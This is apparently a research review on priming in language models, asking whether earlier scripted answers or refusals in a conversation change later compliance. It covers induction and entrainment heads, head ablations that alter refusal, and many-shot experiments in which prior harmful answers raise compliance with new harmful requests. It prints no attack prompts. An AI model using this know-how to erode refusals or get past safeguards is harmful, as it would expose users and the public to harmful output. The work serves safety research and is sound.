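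A chat model's weights are fixed, so it can't undergo the kind of lasting change that Chang and colleagues had in mind. It might therefore show only something like residual activation, with no inverse frequency effect. This has to be tested, and the result affects what priming would predict about compliance.

### Measuring priming in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure priming without waiting for the model to produce the structure they care about. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, used the difference

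log P(target | same-structure prime) − log P(target | other-structure prime).

One of their target sentences is "The professor sent the tea to the band". The prime with the same structure is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the prime with a different structure is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie".

Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the matching prime and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the other one. (The sentences in this experiment had an average probability of around 10⁻¹⁸, since a sentence is one of an enormous number of possible continuations.) The natural logarithms are −40.35 and −40.75, and the difference is 0.40. A positive difference means that the matching structure made the target more likely, in this case 1.5 times as likely.

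The second prime is a better control than an empty context, because any earlier sentence might change the probability of the next one by setting a topic or a style. The two primes about the pilot say the same thing in nearly the same words, so any difference in their effects has to come from sentence structure. The commitment experiments by Meincke and colleagues had no such control.

A single positive score isn't enough to show structural priming. Prepositional primes might make every later sentence more likely, whatever its structure. The score for prepositional targets would then be positive, and the score for double-object targets would be negative by the same amount. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and count it as a preference for one kind of prime. Adding the two scores cancels the bias, and anything left over is a response to the match between prime and target.

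### What GPT-2 did

Sinclair and colleagues built about 1.3 million pairs of primes and targets. In the strictest set, the two sentences share no nouns or verbs and contain no words that people associate with each other. The researchers tested several small models and studied GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, most closely. The percentages below show how often the model gave the target a higher probability after the matching prime than after the other prime. A model unaffected by structure would score about 50%. The last column gives the priming score when the prime was the target sentence itself, as a ceiling.

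| Target structure | Example | Matching prime won | Score for an identical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The nurse purchased the beer | 60.5% | 2.5 |
| Passive | The beer was purchased by the nurse | 81.0% | 7.2 |
| Prepositional | A pilot bought a pie for an attorney | 65.4% | 9.2 |
| Double object | A pilot bought an attorney a pie | 72.1% | 10.1 |

GPT-2 large was sensitive to structure even when the words had nothing in common. The effect was stronger for passives, which are rarer in English, than for actives. None of the sets with partly shared words came near the ceiling. A score of 10.1 means a sentence became more than 20,000 times as likely, so GPT-2 tends far more strongly to copy a sentence outright than to reuse a structure with new words.

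Two further tests measured the effects of recency and repetition. In the recency test, the context always contained one prime and three filler sentences such as "you might come", and only the prime's position changed. Priming was strongest when the prime came immediately before the target. When the prime was farthest from the target, the effect was much weaker for the two giving structures but still fairly strong for actives and passives. In the repetition test, Sinclair and colleagues placed one to five matching primes before the target, and the score rose with each added prime. However, they always used a single non-matching prime for comparison, so some of the rise may come from having more text of any kind.

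GPT-2 also differed from people in two ways. People reuse the structure of nonsense sentences ("the waitress brunks the book to the monk") about as readily as that of sensible ones. When Sinclair and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on grammatical nonsense such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect turned negative for active and prepositional targets and shrank for the other two. For active and double-object targets, the largest boost came when the prime and target shared function words, such as "the" and "is". In people, a shared verb strengthens priming, but shared function words have little effect.

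### Newer models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the test on the giving sentences with models of about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2, Mistral and their chat-trained versions. Priming in these models was lopsided. Only 26% to 38% of items had positive scores for both structures, and the double-object form usually benefited at the expense of the other. Of all the models they tested, GPT-2 large was the least lopsided and the chat version of Llama 2 was the most.

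Part of this comes from the measure. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" share their first four words. If a double-object prime makes those words more likely, it raises the double-object score and lowers the prepositional score by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore counted only the words from the first one that differs. The negative correlation between the two scores then weakened, but in the chat version of Llama 2 it was still −0.52, compared with −0.76 before.

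Word-by-word scoring also showed that when the prime and target shared nouns, the repeated nouns became more likely but the words around them did not. This is word copying, with no sign that the structure itself became more likely. A shared verb also made later nouns more likely, as though the model better represented who was giving what to whom. Across all the conditions, shared words predicted priming better than any other factor Jumelet and colleagues measured, and prepositions and determiners were among the strongest predictors. All the factors together explained only about a quarter of the variation.

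These experiments score sentences that a researcher wrote. Cai and colleagues instead had chat models complete sentence fragments, including those about the racing driver and the patient from the human experiment. They presented each of 32 pairs of fragments a thousand times and counted how often the second completion was prepositional.

| Model | After a prepositional completion | After a double-object completion | Factor by which the odds rose |
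|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 71% | 58% | 1.8 |
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 81% | 51% | 4.1 |

ChatGPT's factor is within the human range of 1.67 to 3.26, and Vicuna's is above it. Both models also showed a lexical boost. These results are more relevant to compliance because the models completed the primes themselves, so the earlier text was partly their own, as a chat model's earlier answer normally is.

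Longer conversations produce a similar convergence. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking and had them discuss in pairs what makes a day a good day. They took the grammatical patterns that each agent used in the second half of a conversation and checked whether its partner had used them in the first half. For a pattern of average frequency, the odds were about 22% higher than with a partner from some other conversation. In 650 human telephone calls, the same analysis gave about 26%. The topic never changed, so shared subject matter cannot explain the convergence. (Twelve of the original 136 conversations ended in repeating loops, and Kandra and colleagues left them out.)

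They avoid calling the result priming. Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and GPT-4o has access to the exact wording of the whole conversation, which no human speaker has. This is some reason to expect the effect to fade more slowly in models than in people. Ren and Wang's base models fit that expectation, but most of their chat-trained models do not.

Pucci and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests, on seven base models including Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Each model read a prime and then freely completed a sentence such as "The student sent the ...". Most completions used neither structure, but all seven models produced each structure more often after a matching prime than after a prime in the other structure. The differences were small, ranging from 0.09 to 0.28 in Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages. An h of 0.2 corresponds to a rise from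 50% to 60% or from 10% to about 17%. When the new sentence reused a noun from the prime, double-object completions became more common still, by a further 0.27 to 0.47.

Even these small effects are in some doubt, because the classifier that labelled the completions was unreliable on the sentences that matter. Human annotators agreed with between 50% and 72% of its prepositional labels, depending on the model. When Pucci and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,700 completions they had labelled by hand, they found only partial support for priming. A small effect in free writing is still plausible, given the results from fixed sentences, but its size is uncertain.

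The evidence therefore covers base models better than the assistants whose compliance needs explaining. ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the small chat models all repeated structures to some degree, but none of the tests included a request that a model might refuse.

### Does a surprising prime have a larger effect on a model?

Zhou and colleagues tested the inverse frequency effect. They first estimated how strongly each of 22 verbs leans towards the prepositional form in a given model. Then they used each verb in a prime, followed the prime with targets that contained other verbs, and measured the average share of probability the model gave to the prepositional version.

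This share should fall as the prime's verb becomes more biased towards the prepositional form, whichever structure the prime has. With such a verb, a prepositional prime is less surprising and so does less to encourage another prepositional sentence, while a double-object prime is more surprising and so does more to encourage another double object. Both lines on the graph should therefore slope downwards, whereas under residual activation they would be flat.

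The slopes below come from sentences with a pronoun as recipient ("gave him a book"). A slope of −0.08 means the prepositional share would drop by eight percentage points between a verb that never takes a preposition and one that always does. An asterisk marks slopes whose 95% confidence interval is entirely below zero.

| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
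| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* |

GPT-2 shows no clear effect, Llama 2 shows some, and GPT-3 shows it after both kinds of prime. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more like error-driven learners. The trend is rough. By their figures, GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of the larger Llama, but its slope after a double-object prime is no steeper. The effect is also weaker than priming itself. In GPT-3, changing the prime's structure moved the prepositional share by up to 18 points, while changing the verb moved it by at most eight. When the recipient was a noun instead of a pronoun, every model's confidence interval included zero.

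Jumelet and colleagues found the same effect using a different method. Primes had more influence when the model assigned them a low probability, and double-object primes were more effective when their verb favoured the prepositional form. This may also explain why double-object primes have the larger effect in models. Most verbs favour the prepositional form in these models, so a double-object prime is usually less probable. American English speakers seem to favour the double object, by about two to one in some studies, and in people the prepositional form usually shows the larger priming effect.

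A model can evidently behave as if it were learning from its errors while processing text, even though its weights never change. Zhou and colleagues infer that the network computes something like an error signal as it processes the prime, relying on the argument from psycholinguistics that nothing else could produce the inverse frequency effect. That argument is weaker for language models than for people, because models learn from human text, in which surprising structures already have more influence on later sentences. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the pattern indirectly, through this training. GPT-2 small, by contrast, showed no sign of the effect when the prime was merely in its context, though it did show the effect when Zhou and colleagues updated its weights on the prime.

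The two explanations have different consequences for compliance. A general error signal would apply to anything the model assigned a low probability, including an answer where a refusal was more likely, whereas a habit picked up from human sentences might apply only to sentence structure.

### What priming would predict about compliance

Suppose that complying behaved like a double object. An experimenter could script either an answer or a refusal to the same opening request and compute

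log odds(answer to the target | earlier answer) − log odds(answer to the target | earlier refusal).

This is nearly the measure that Sinclair and colleagues used, because odds and probabilities are practically equal for sentences with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Compliance rates can be anywhere between 0% and 100%, so odds are the better choice for them. If a model answered the target 30% of the time after an answer and 20% of the time after a refusal, the score would be 0.54. The research on sentences gives three predictions about when the score should be high.

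If priming is at work, recent answers should have more influence than distant ones. Suppose a user asks which of three restaurants is the worst, gets an answer, and later asks which of two hotels is worse. The model should be most likely to pick a hotel if it picked a restaurant immediately before, and less likely if a few neutral questions about opening hours came between. Several earlier verdicts should have more effect than one. A fair test would keep the length of the conversation constant and move only the relevant exchange, as Sinclair and colleagues did with their fillers. However, a lack of fading would not refute priming.

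Similar wording should have a stronger effect than similar meaning alone. After "Which restaurant is the worst?", the question "Which hotel is the worst?" should benefit more than "Where would you least like to stay?", although the two ask for much the same thing. The results on function words suggest that overlap in those words and in the form of the reply should help too. This prediction is the most useful for separating the accounts, because if a model simply follows instructions, the phrasing of an earlier question should make little difference as long as its meaning is clear. But requests with similar wording usually have similar topics, so an experimenter has to vary the two separately.

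The third prediction, based on the inverse frequency effect, is that answering a request the model normally refuses should raise later compliance more than answering an ordinary one. Let p be the rate at which the model answers the first request when nothing precedes it. For a harmless factual question, p might be 0.99, and the learning rule then adds only 0.01η. For a verdict that the model gives one time in five, p is 0.20 and the rule adds 0.80η, eighty times as much. The same reasoning applies to refusals. A chat model is expected to decline an outrageous request, so declining one should do little to encourage further refusals, while declining an innocent question should do a lot.

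Error-driven priming predicts that a harmless answer will have little or no effect on later compliance, so finding no effect would not count against the priming account. But Jordan's harmless answers lowered compliance, which a tiny positive effect cannot explain. If the refusals of Jordan's extreme requests were as predictable as they look, they should have primed very little, so the rise in Opus 5's compliance after one of them is weaker evidence against priming than it first appears. But the sharp falls in compliance that some models showed after an unrelated refusal are then harder to attribute to priming.

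The third prediction is also the least distinctive, because the persona and instruction-following accounts would both predict a larger effect from an answer to a request that the model normally refuses. Such an answer gives the model more information about the conversation than an answer to an ordinary question does. It may be evidence that the assistant in this conversation is an unusually frank character, or that the developer has permitted such answers. If the prediction failed, that would not count against the residual activation theory, which does not predict the larger effect.

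Structural priming provides clean evidence because the alternative sentences mean nearly the same thing, as with "The nurse purchased the beer" and "The beer was purchased by the nurse." A speaker who repeats the passive has learned nothing from the first sentence that would justify using it again. The analogy with compliance is weaker throughout because complying and refusing differ in meaning. No experimenter can write an answer and a refusal that differ only in form, so any comparison between them changes what the conversation implies as well as what the model has just done. Researchers can reduce the problem, for instance by varying the wording of an answer while keeping its content fixed, but then they are testing the effect of wording rather than of compliance itself.

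Compliance is also a much looser category than a grammatical structure. A double object is a few kinds of phrase in a fixed order, whereas a model can comply with requests in many ways, from giving a single name to writing a long essay. A network may not treat all of these as one thing that it could repeat.

Finally, speakers can choose between a double object and a preposition, whereas training pushes a chat model towards either answering or refusing. The closest parallel in English is a verb like "donate", which allows only the prepositional form. Ivanova and colleagues found in 2012 that priming from ordinary verbs disappears with verbs of this kind. Hearing "gave the library a book", for example, does not lead people to say "donated the library a book". A request that a model almost always refuses may be more like "donate" than "give".

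The arithmetic supports this. In people, priming with a repeated word multiplies the odds of reusing a sentence structure by about 3.26, a shift of 1.2 in log odds. The same shift would take a model from answering half the time to answering 77% of the time, but would raise a 1% compliance rate only to about 3%. Some of the effects in the compliance experiments are far larger. In the commitment test by Meincke and colleagues, the earlier exchange multiplied the average odds of compliance by 5.5. In their older experiment, the shift for GPT-4o mini on the drug question was about 9.5 in log odds, even if we count the final 100% as only 99%. In the research on sentences, the only priming scores that large come from GPT-2 reading the same sentence twice.

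## Which parts of a transformer repeat what came earlier?

Researchers have traced much of the copying in GPT-2 and other transformers to particular attention heads. If models repeat earlier compliance mechanically, these heads probably contribute, and switching them off should weaken the effect.

Researchers switch off, or ablate, a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value. They then run the model again and see what has changed. They usually also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison, because any damage to a network may change its behaviour.

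### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions Marta Kowalska and, some pages later, reaches the word "Marta" again. Another head, in an earlier layer, has recorded at each token which token came before it, so the position of "Kowalska" records that "Marta" preceded it. The induction head uses this record to attend to that position and raises the probability of "Kowalska". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A before, a second A makes another B more likely.

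They identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counts if, on the second pass, it attends to the token that came next the first time and makes that token more likely. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, it is about as pure a case of priming in the narrow sense as a model could have.

In chat conversations, the same marker opens every assistant reply. When the marker appears again, an induction head should attend to the first word of the previous reply. If that reply began with "I'm sorry", the head should make "I'm" and then "sorry" more likely in the next one. This is only an inference from how the heads work, and chat training may well counteract it. But it is a reason to look for narrow priming in the opening words of replies, which often determine whether a reply is a refusal.

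Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They argued that some heads match loosely, predicting B after something similar to A. They studied 34 transformers. Induction heads formed early in training, when the models suddenly got better at using earlier tokens to predict later ones. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. Ablating the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

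*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from newer models tested on predicting artificial token sequences. With their induction heads ablated, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model of 3 billion still beat chance but did much worse than before. Ablating random heads had little effect.

### Copying a word or learning a task

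Copying works well on artificial sequences, but a new request usually needs a new answer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. If researchers record the average output of such a head over correct examples and insert it into a run with scrambled examples, the correct answer becomes more likely again.

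Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, ten examples of a task followed by a new case. Some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads to a degree, so they ablated each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt performance about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads hurt it seriously, and the difference between the two kinds grew with model size.

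The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from using different measures. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text, and on that measure induction heads do matter more in all but the smallest models.

Induction heads and function-vector heads correspond roughly to the narrow and broad senses of priming. If earlier compliance works through function-vector heads, the model has picked up a task from the earlier exchange, which is priming only in the broad sense. The distinction is not sharp, however, because many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

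Copying is easiest to see when it leads to mistakes. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models examples with consistently wrong labels, such as vegetables labelled "sport", and then asked for the label of a new item. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrong examples than with 40 correct ones. It chose the wrong label that the examples suggested about twice as often as it did with no examples, so confusion alone doesn't explain the drop.

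Halawi and colleagues also applied the model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Correct and wrong examples led to similar accuracy until about layer 13, after which the wrong ones lowered it. The researchers ablated five late heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier items. On average across 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples, and it barely reduced accuracy when the examples were correct. They had picked the heads using only a toy task, so the same heads evidently copy labels in quite different tasks.

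A model can learn a rule from examples that are consistently wrong. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found two further groups of heads that take part when the examples are false. The models seem to compute the normal answer first and then apply a change inferred from the examples, such as adding one when every sum in the examples is one too high. A model that treated requests in this way could infer from earlier turns that it should answer where it would normally refuse. That would be closer to learning a rule than to copying, in which late heads would override a refusal prepared by the middle layers with whatever the context contains.

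### Words that return without a cue

An induction head makes an earlier word more likely only when the word that preceded it appears again. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that an earlier word becomes more likely even without that repetition, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. In one test, they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes. The distracting words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. "Promotion" is irrelevant to the question, so this too is priming in the narrow sense.

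An increase of this size may have no visible effect, since a word whose probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 will still almost never appear. But a factor of 10 to 100 shifts the log odds by about 2.3 to 4.6, compared with 1.7 in the commitment test by Meincke and colleagues. Entrainment is therefore strong enough to produce an effect of that size if the choice between answering and refusing depends on one or two words.

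False statements have a larger effect than true ones. When a model is asked where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raises the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the probability of "Asia". This resembles the inverse frequency effect, because a false statement is presumably more surprising, but Niu and colleagues did not measure surprise and disclaim any connection with human psycholinguistics.

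To find the attention heads that make the model repeat a distracting word, the researchers attached a switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. The search selected 3% to 10% of the heads, depending on the kind of fact. For capital cities it selected 36. On average, the distracting city ranked 1,757th among the model's possible next tokens without a distracting statement and 38th with one. Turning off the 36 heads moved it back to 1,290th. Scores on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by about 3% at most.

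But the ablation did more than undo the distraction. Niu and colleagues measured the correct city's lead over the distracting one in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The lead was 10.8 without the statement, 7.7 with it, and 13.2 with the statement present and the heads switched off. Even without the statement, switching off the heads widened the lead from 10.8 to 11.6. The effect clearly depends on these heads, but some of them must also have other functions.

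### Does entrainment fade in larger models?

Commercial assistants are probably much larger than the models in these experiments, so it matters how entrainment changes with size. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared seven models of one family, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As model size increased, false statements in the context had less effect and random words had more. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", added 9.69 to the logit of the false answer in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word in the context added 0.82 to its own logit in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. A second family showed the same pattern.

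Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, scored whole sentences instead of single words in 26 models from seven families. They compared each sentence's average log probability per token with and without that sentence in the context. For an opinion statement, including the sentence raised this average by 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. Each token therefore became about 50 times as likely, on average, in the smaller model and nearly 30 times as likely in the larger one.

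True statements followed the same downward trend, but for false statements the effect grew slightly with model size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models and scored different units of text, and either difference might explain the conflict. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect entrainment to disappear in the largest assistants.

Model size also seems to affect what carries over. In Liu and Chu's larger models, an opinion statement gave a bigger boost to sentences that had not appeared in the context than it did in their smaller models. They suggest that small models rely more on repeating tokens, while large models pick up topic and style. This is relevant to compliance because answers to two different requests may share few words but have a similar style.

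One of Liu and Chu's tests resembles the opinion requests that Jordan used. They took questions from an international values survey and placed a statement supporting or opposing one item before a question about another. When a model's answer without any context had been supportive, it stayed supportive 82.1% of the time after a supporting statement and 73.4% after an opposing one, averaged over six models. When the original answer had been opposed, it stayed opposed 54.9% of the time after a supporting statement and 63.6% after an opposing one. In both cases, the earlier statement's attitude shifted the answers by about nine percentage points. The measure is rough because they classified each answer by its similarity to two statements that another model had written.

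Chat training weakened the effect on factual questions. After a false statement, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 22.4% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 79.2% to 55.3% in the chat version. Ren and Wang's results on repeated words are consistent with this. On the survey questions, however, chat training made some models more consistent and others less.

### General heads and specialised heads

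Niu and colleagues found a different set of attention heads for each kind of fact. If copying always depended on such specialised heads, an answer on one topic could hardly affect how the model responds to a request on another.

Liu and Chu ran 16 searches, each covering one kind of fact, and looked for heads that at least 8 of them had selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of all heads. Ablating them reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while ablating random heads left it at 2.01. Ablating the specialised set for each kind of fact reduced average entrainment to 0.05, but damaged the model's ordinary accuracy more.

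Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied the same question across 19 relations, from capital cities to parts of objects. Their distractions were true statements, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched for 80 heads in Llama 3.1 8B using all the relations together, then for 80 using each relation separately. Of the 80 heads found using all the relations, 75 also turned up in at least one of the separate searches. Heads that few of the separate searches selected had almost no effect.

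When Zheng and Shi used one relation to find a set of heads, the set worked best on that relation, less well on related ones and least well on unrelated ones. Copying therefore seems to rely on a general group of heads and on others that depend on the content. If compliance worked the same way, complying once would make complying again somewhat more likely whatever the topics, and more likely still if the topics were similar. However, these experiments used short templates with one-word answers, and a search that rewards suppressing a wrong word may not find the heads that matter in a conversation.

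### Conversational inertia

In longer exchanges, attention looks even more like repetition. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies models acting as agents, which repeatedly read an observation and respond with an action. Each token in a new reply attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the model's own earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about level. Wan and colleagues call this pattern, and the imitation they associate with it, conversational inertia.

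If imitation harms an agent, periodically deleting its history should help. Wan and colleagues let the history grow to 12 rounds, deleted all but the latest round, and repeated this. They compared this with keeping everything, keeping only the last six rounds, and clearing the history but adding a summary. The table gives average scores out of 100 over eight tasks, including mazes, games and online shopping.

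| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Every model did better overall with periodic clearing than with its full history, although GPT-4o mini did better with the full history on two of the eight tasks. Qwen3-8B's score in the maze rose from 39 to 83. Adding summaries brought no further improvement on average, which suggests that the agents needed little of the information in the deleted rounds.

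It is less clear that the agents improved because they stopped imitating themselves. Clearing the history removes old observations as well as old replies, and it shortens the text. It also reduced the agents' attention to matching positions by only 7%. Li and colleagues tested the effect of replies more directly by replacing only the model's replies and keeping the user's messages, but they did not measure attention.

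Wan and colleagues also trained models to prefer the actions they chose with a short history over those they chose with a long one. This reduced attention to matching positions by about 11% in Qwen3-8B and raised its score under periodic clearing from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama's score hardly changed. Attention to matching positions fell more than attention to earlier replies in general, so the training did not simply make the model attend less to its history. But training alters the whole network, so it could have reduced both the attention and the imitation without one causing the other.

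To test directly whether attention affects a model's predictions, Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, changed only the attention of four heads in the smallest GPT-2. These heads seemed to identify a verb's subject, since they normally attend from the verb to it. After "The flower by the bed is", the model should prefer "blooming" to "made". When the four heads were forced to attend only to "bed", the model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means it treats the flower as the subject and 0 means it treats the bed as the subject. The model therefore still mostly preferred words that suit a flower. On this measure, interfering with those four heads had no significantly greater effect than interfering with four random ones, though a second measure, which covered all possible next words, did show a small difference. Other parts of the network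 may carry the same information about the subject.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that the model attended to text added to harmful requests equally whether it complied or refused. An assistant may likewise attend closely to its earlier answers without becoming more likely to comply because of them.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

The same problem arises with information stored in activations. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Halawi and colleagues point out that probes often succeed easily, because activations consist of so many numbers that a simple property can usually be found among them.

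For example, Zhou, McCoy and Frank studied structural priming in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They gave Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) several primes with the same verb and structure, then recorded its activations at the verb of the next sentence. They averaged these activations over ten such sequences to get a steering vector, which they added to the activations at the verb of a new sentence that had no primes before it.

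Adding the vectors induced priming from layer 15 of 40 onwards. Vectors from prepositional primes made the prepositional form more likely for all 22 verbs, and those from double-object primes made it less likely. At layer 10, vectors from both kinds of prime often changed the likelihood of the prepositional form in the same direction, even though a probe could already identify the prime's structure in these early layers.

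The vectors also did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect, in which less expected primes have more influence. That effect appears when a model processes the primes themselves. With the vectors, a prepositional prime had more influence if its verb usually takes a preposition. The verb's preference added to the effect of the structure.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank then looked for an error signal, which they defined as

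e = b − s,

where b is the model's usual preference for the prepositional form with the prime's verb, from 0 to 1, and s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double object. If b is 0.8, a prepositional prime gives an error of −0.2 and a double-object prime gives 0.8. They could read this quantity from the vectors. When they edited it, from layer 15 onwards, the model's preferences shifted much as error-driven learning predicts. Without the edit, the vectors showed no sign of error-driven learning.

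So an error signal can be readable, and editing it can change the output, without the signal driving the model's behaviour by itself. The result applies only to vectors taken at the verb, and other methods might capture more. The structure of the prime also accounts for part of the error signal, so the editing may not have isolated surprise. Even so, the experiment distinguishes two processes that the word "priming" can cover. Adding a fixed vector resembles residual activation, whereas reading the primes seems to involve further computation.

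To test whether a model's internal record of having answered a similar request affects compliance, an experimenter would have to change that record, leave the text alone and see whether the probability of refusal changed. Training a probe to detect the record would not be enough, because the model would almost certainly need such a record to continue the conversation sensibly, even if it had no effect on refusal.

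### Wording, format and refusals

Induction and entrainment act mainly on tokens, and the attention that Wan and colleagues describe follows positions, so we should expect models to reuse phrases, openings and layouts more than decisions. Refusals tend to resemble one another whatever the topic, while answers to different requests may share little beyond their format. Copying heads should therefore make refusals more repeatable than answers, unless the user keeps asking for the same kind of thing. This fits Jordan's finding that compliance fell in most models after an unrelated refusal, but not the finding that it rose in Opus 5.

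No published experiment seems to have ablated induction or entrainment heads and then measured whether an earlier answer still makes a model more likely to comply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) comes nearest, but it tested the effect of answer format within a single prompt, using multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating ten heads that help to select the letter of the answer raised a measure of refusal from about 0.007 to 0.05, while ablating random heads from the same layers left it almost unchanged. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. Having to answer in a certain format can evidently compete with refusal inside a network. But refusal remained rare even after the ablation, and the test did not involve an earlier answer.

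Other researchers have ablated heads that directly affect refusal. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* reports that removing selected heads reduced harmful compliance and left responses to harmless requests mostly intact. Weakening the same heads instead of removing them had weak and inconsistent effects. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a small number of heads in reasoning models that make refusal less likely. These results show that a few heads can change whether a model complies. Neither group selected heads for their role in copying earlier text, so we don't know from these results whether the heads respond to the assistant's earlier replies.

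The missing experiment looks feasible with models whose weights are public. A researcher could compare how a model responds to a request after a scripted answer and after a scripted refusal, then repeat the comparison with the copying heads ablated. If the difference largely disappeared, and ablating random heads didn't have the same effect, priming in the narrow sense would explain most of it. If the difference remained, function-vector heads would be the natural ones to test next. The researcher would have to search for the copying heads in real conversations, because the heads that repeat capital cities may not be the ones that repeat an apology. Ablation could also change how often the model refuses when nothing comes before the request, so the researcher would need to measure that rate with the heads ablated too.

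## Do models learn a general rule to comply from earlier answers?

Experimenters can learn what a model takes from earlier answers by varying the topics of those answers, even though nobody has yet tied compliance to particular copying heads. A primed model could be repeating compliance in general or only compliance with harmful requests. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rises predictably with the number of harmful demonstrations, which either possibility would explain.

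Dai and Patel published the most direct test in June 2026. They designed it to tell the two versions apart.

### Three hypotheses about mixed conversations

Each conversation contained N_b harmless and N_h harmful requests, all of them answered, and ended with a new harmful request. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about the chance that the model would comply:

- **Total count:** the chance is f(N_b + N_h), as it would be under a general rule to comply.
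- **Harmful count:** the chance is f(N_h), and harmless answers make no difference.
- **Joint count:** the chance is f(N_b, N_h). Both kinds matter, but they need not matter equally. Harmless answers might raise harmful compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

The experiment used four chat-trained models with public weights: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The final requests were 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and none appeared among the demonstrations. Each model received every request twice in each condition, with a different random selection of demonstrations each time.

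WildGuard, a model built partly to detect refusals, classified the responses. Any response it did not classify as a refusal counted as compliance, even if it was vague or useless. Meincke and colleagues used a similarly loose definition of compliance.

The design has two limitations. First, all the demonstrated answers were scripted replies from a modified version of GPT-OSS-20B, so three of the four models were reading another model's writing. Second, the assistant answered the request in every demonstration, so harmful and harmless demonstrations differ both in what the user asked and in what the assistant did. Without demonstrations in which the assistant refused harmful requests, we can't tell which difference affects the model.

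### Harmless and harmful answers are not interchangeable

Dai and Patel first tested six totals, from 4 to 128 demonstrations, and at each total varied the harmful share from none to all. Under the total-count hypothesis, the compliance rate should have stayed level at each total. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, it generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every total.

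GPT-OSS-20B hardly reacted to the demonstrations. Its compliance did vary significantly with the harmful share at the larger totals, so Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for all four models. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the result depends on which harmless demonstrations they used. In one version, the harmless requests were rewrites of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure, such as a request for step-by-step instructions for building a PC. With these, GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant difference at any total, while the other three models still did.

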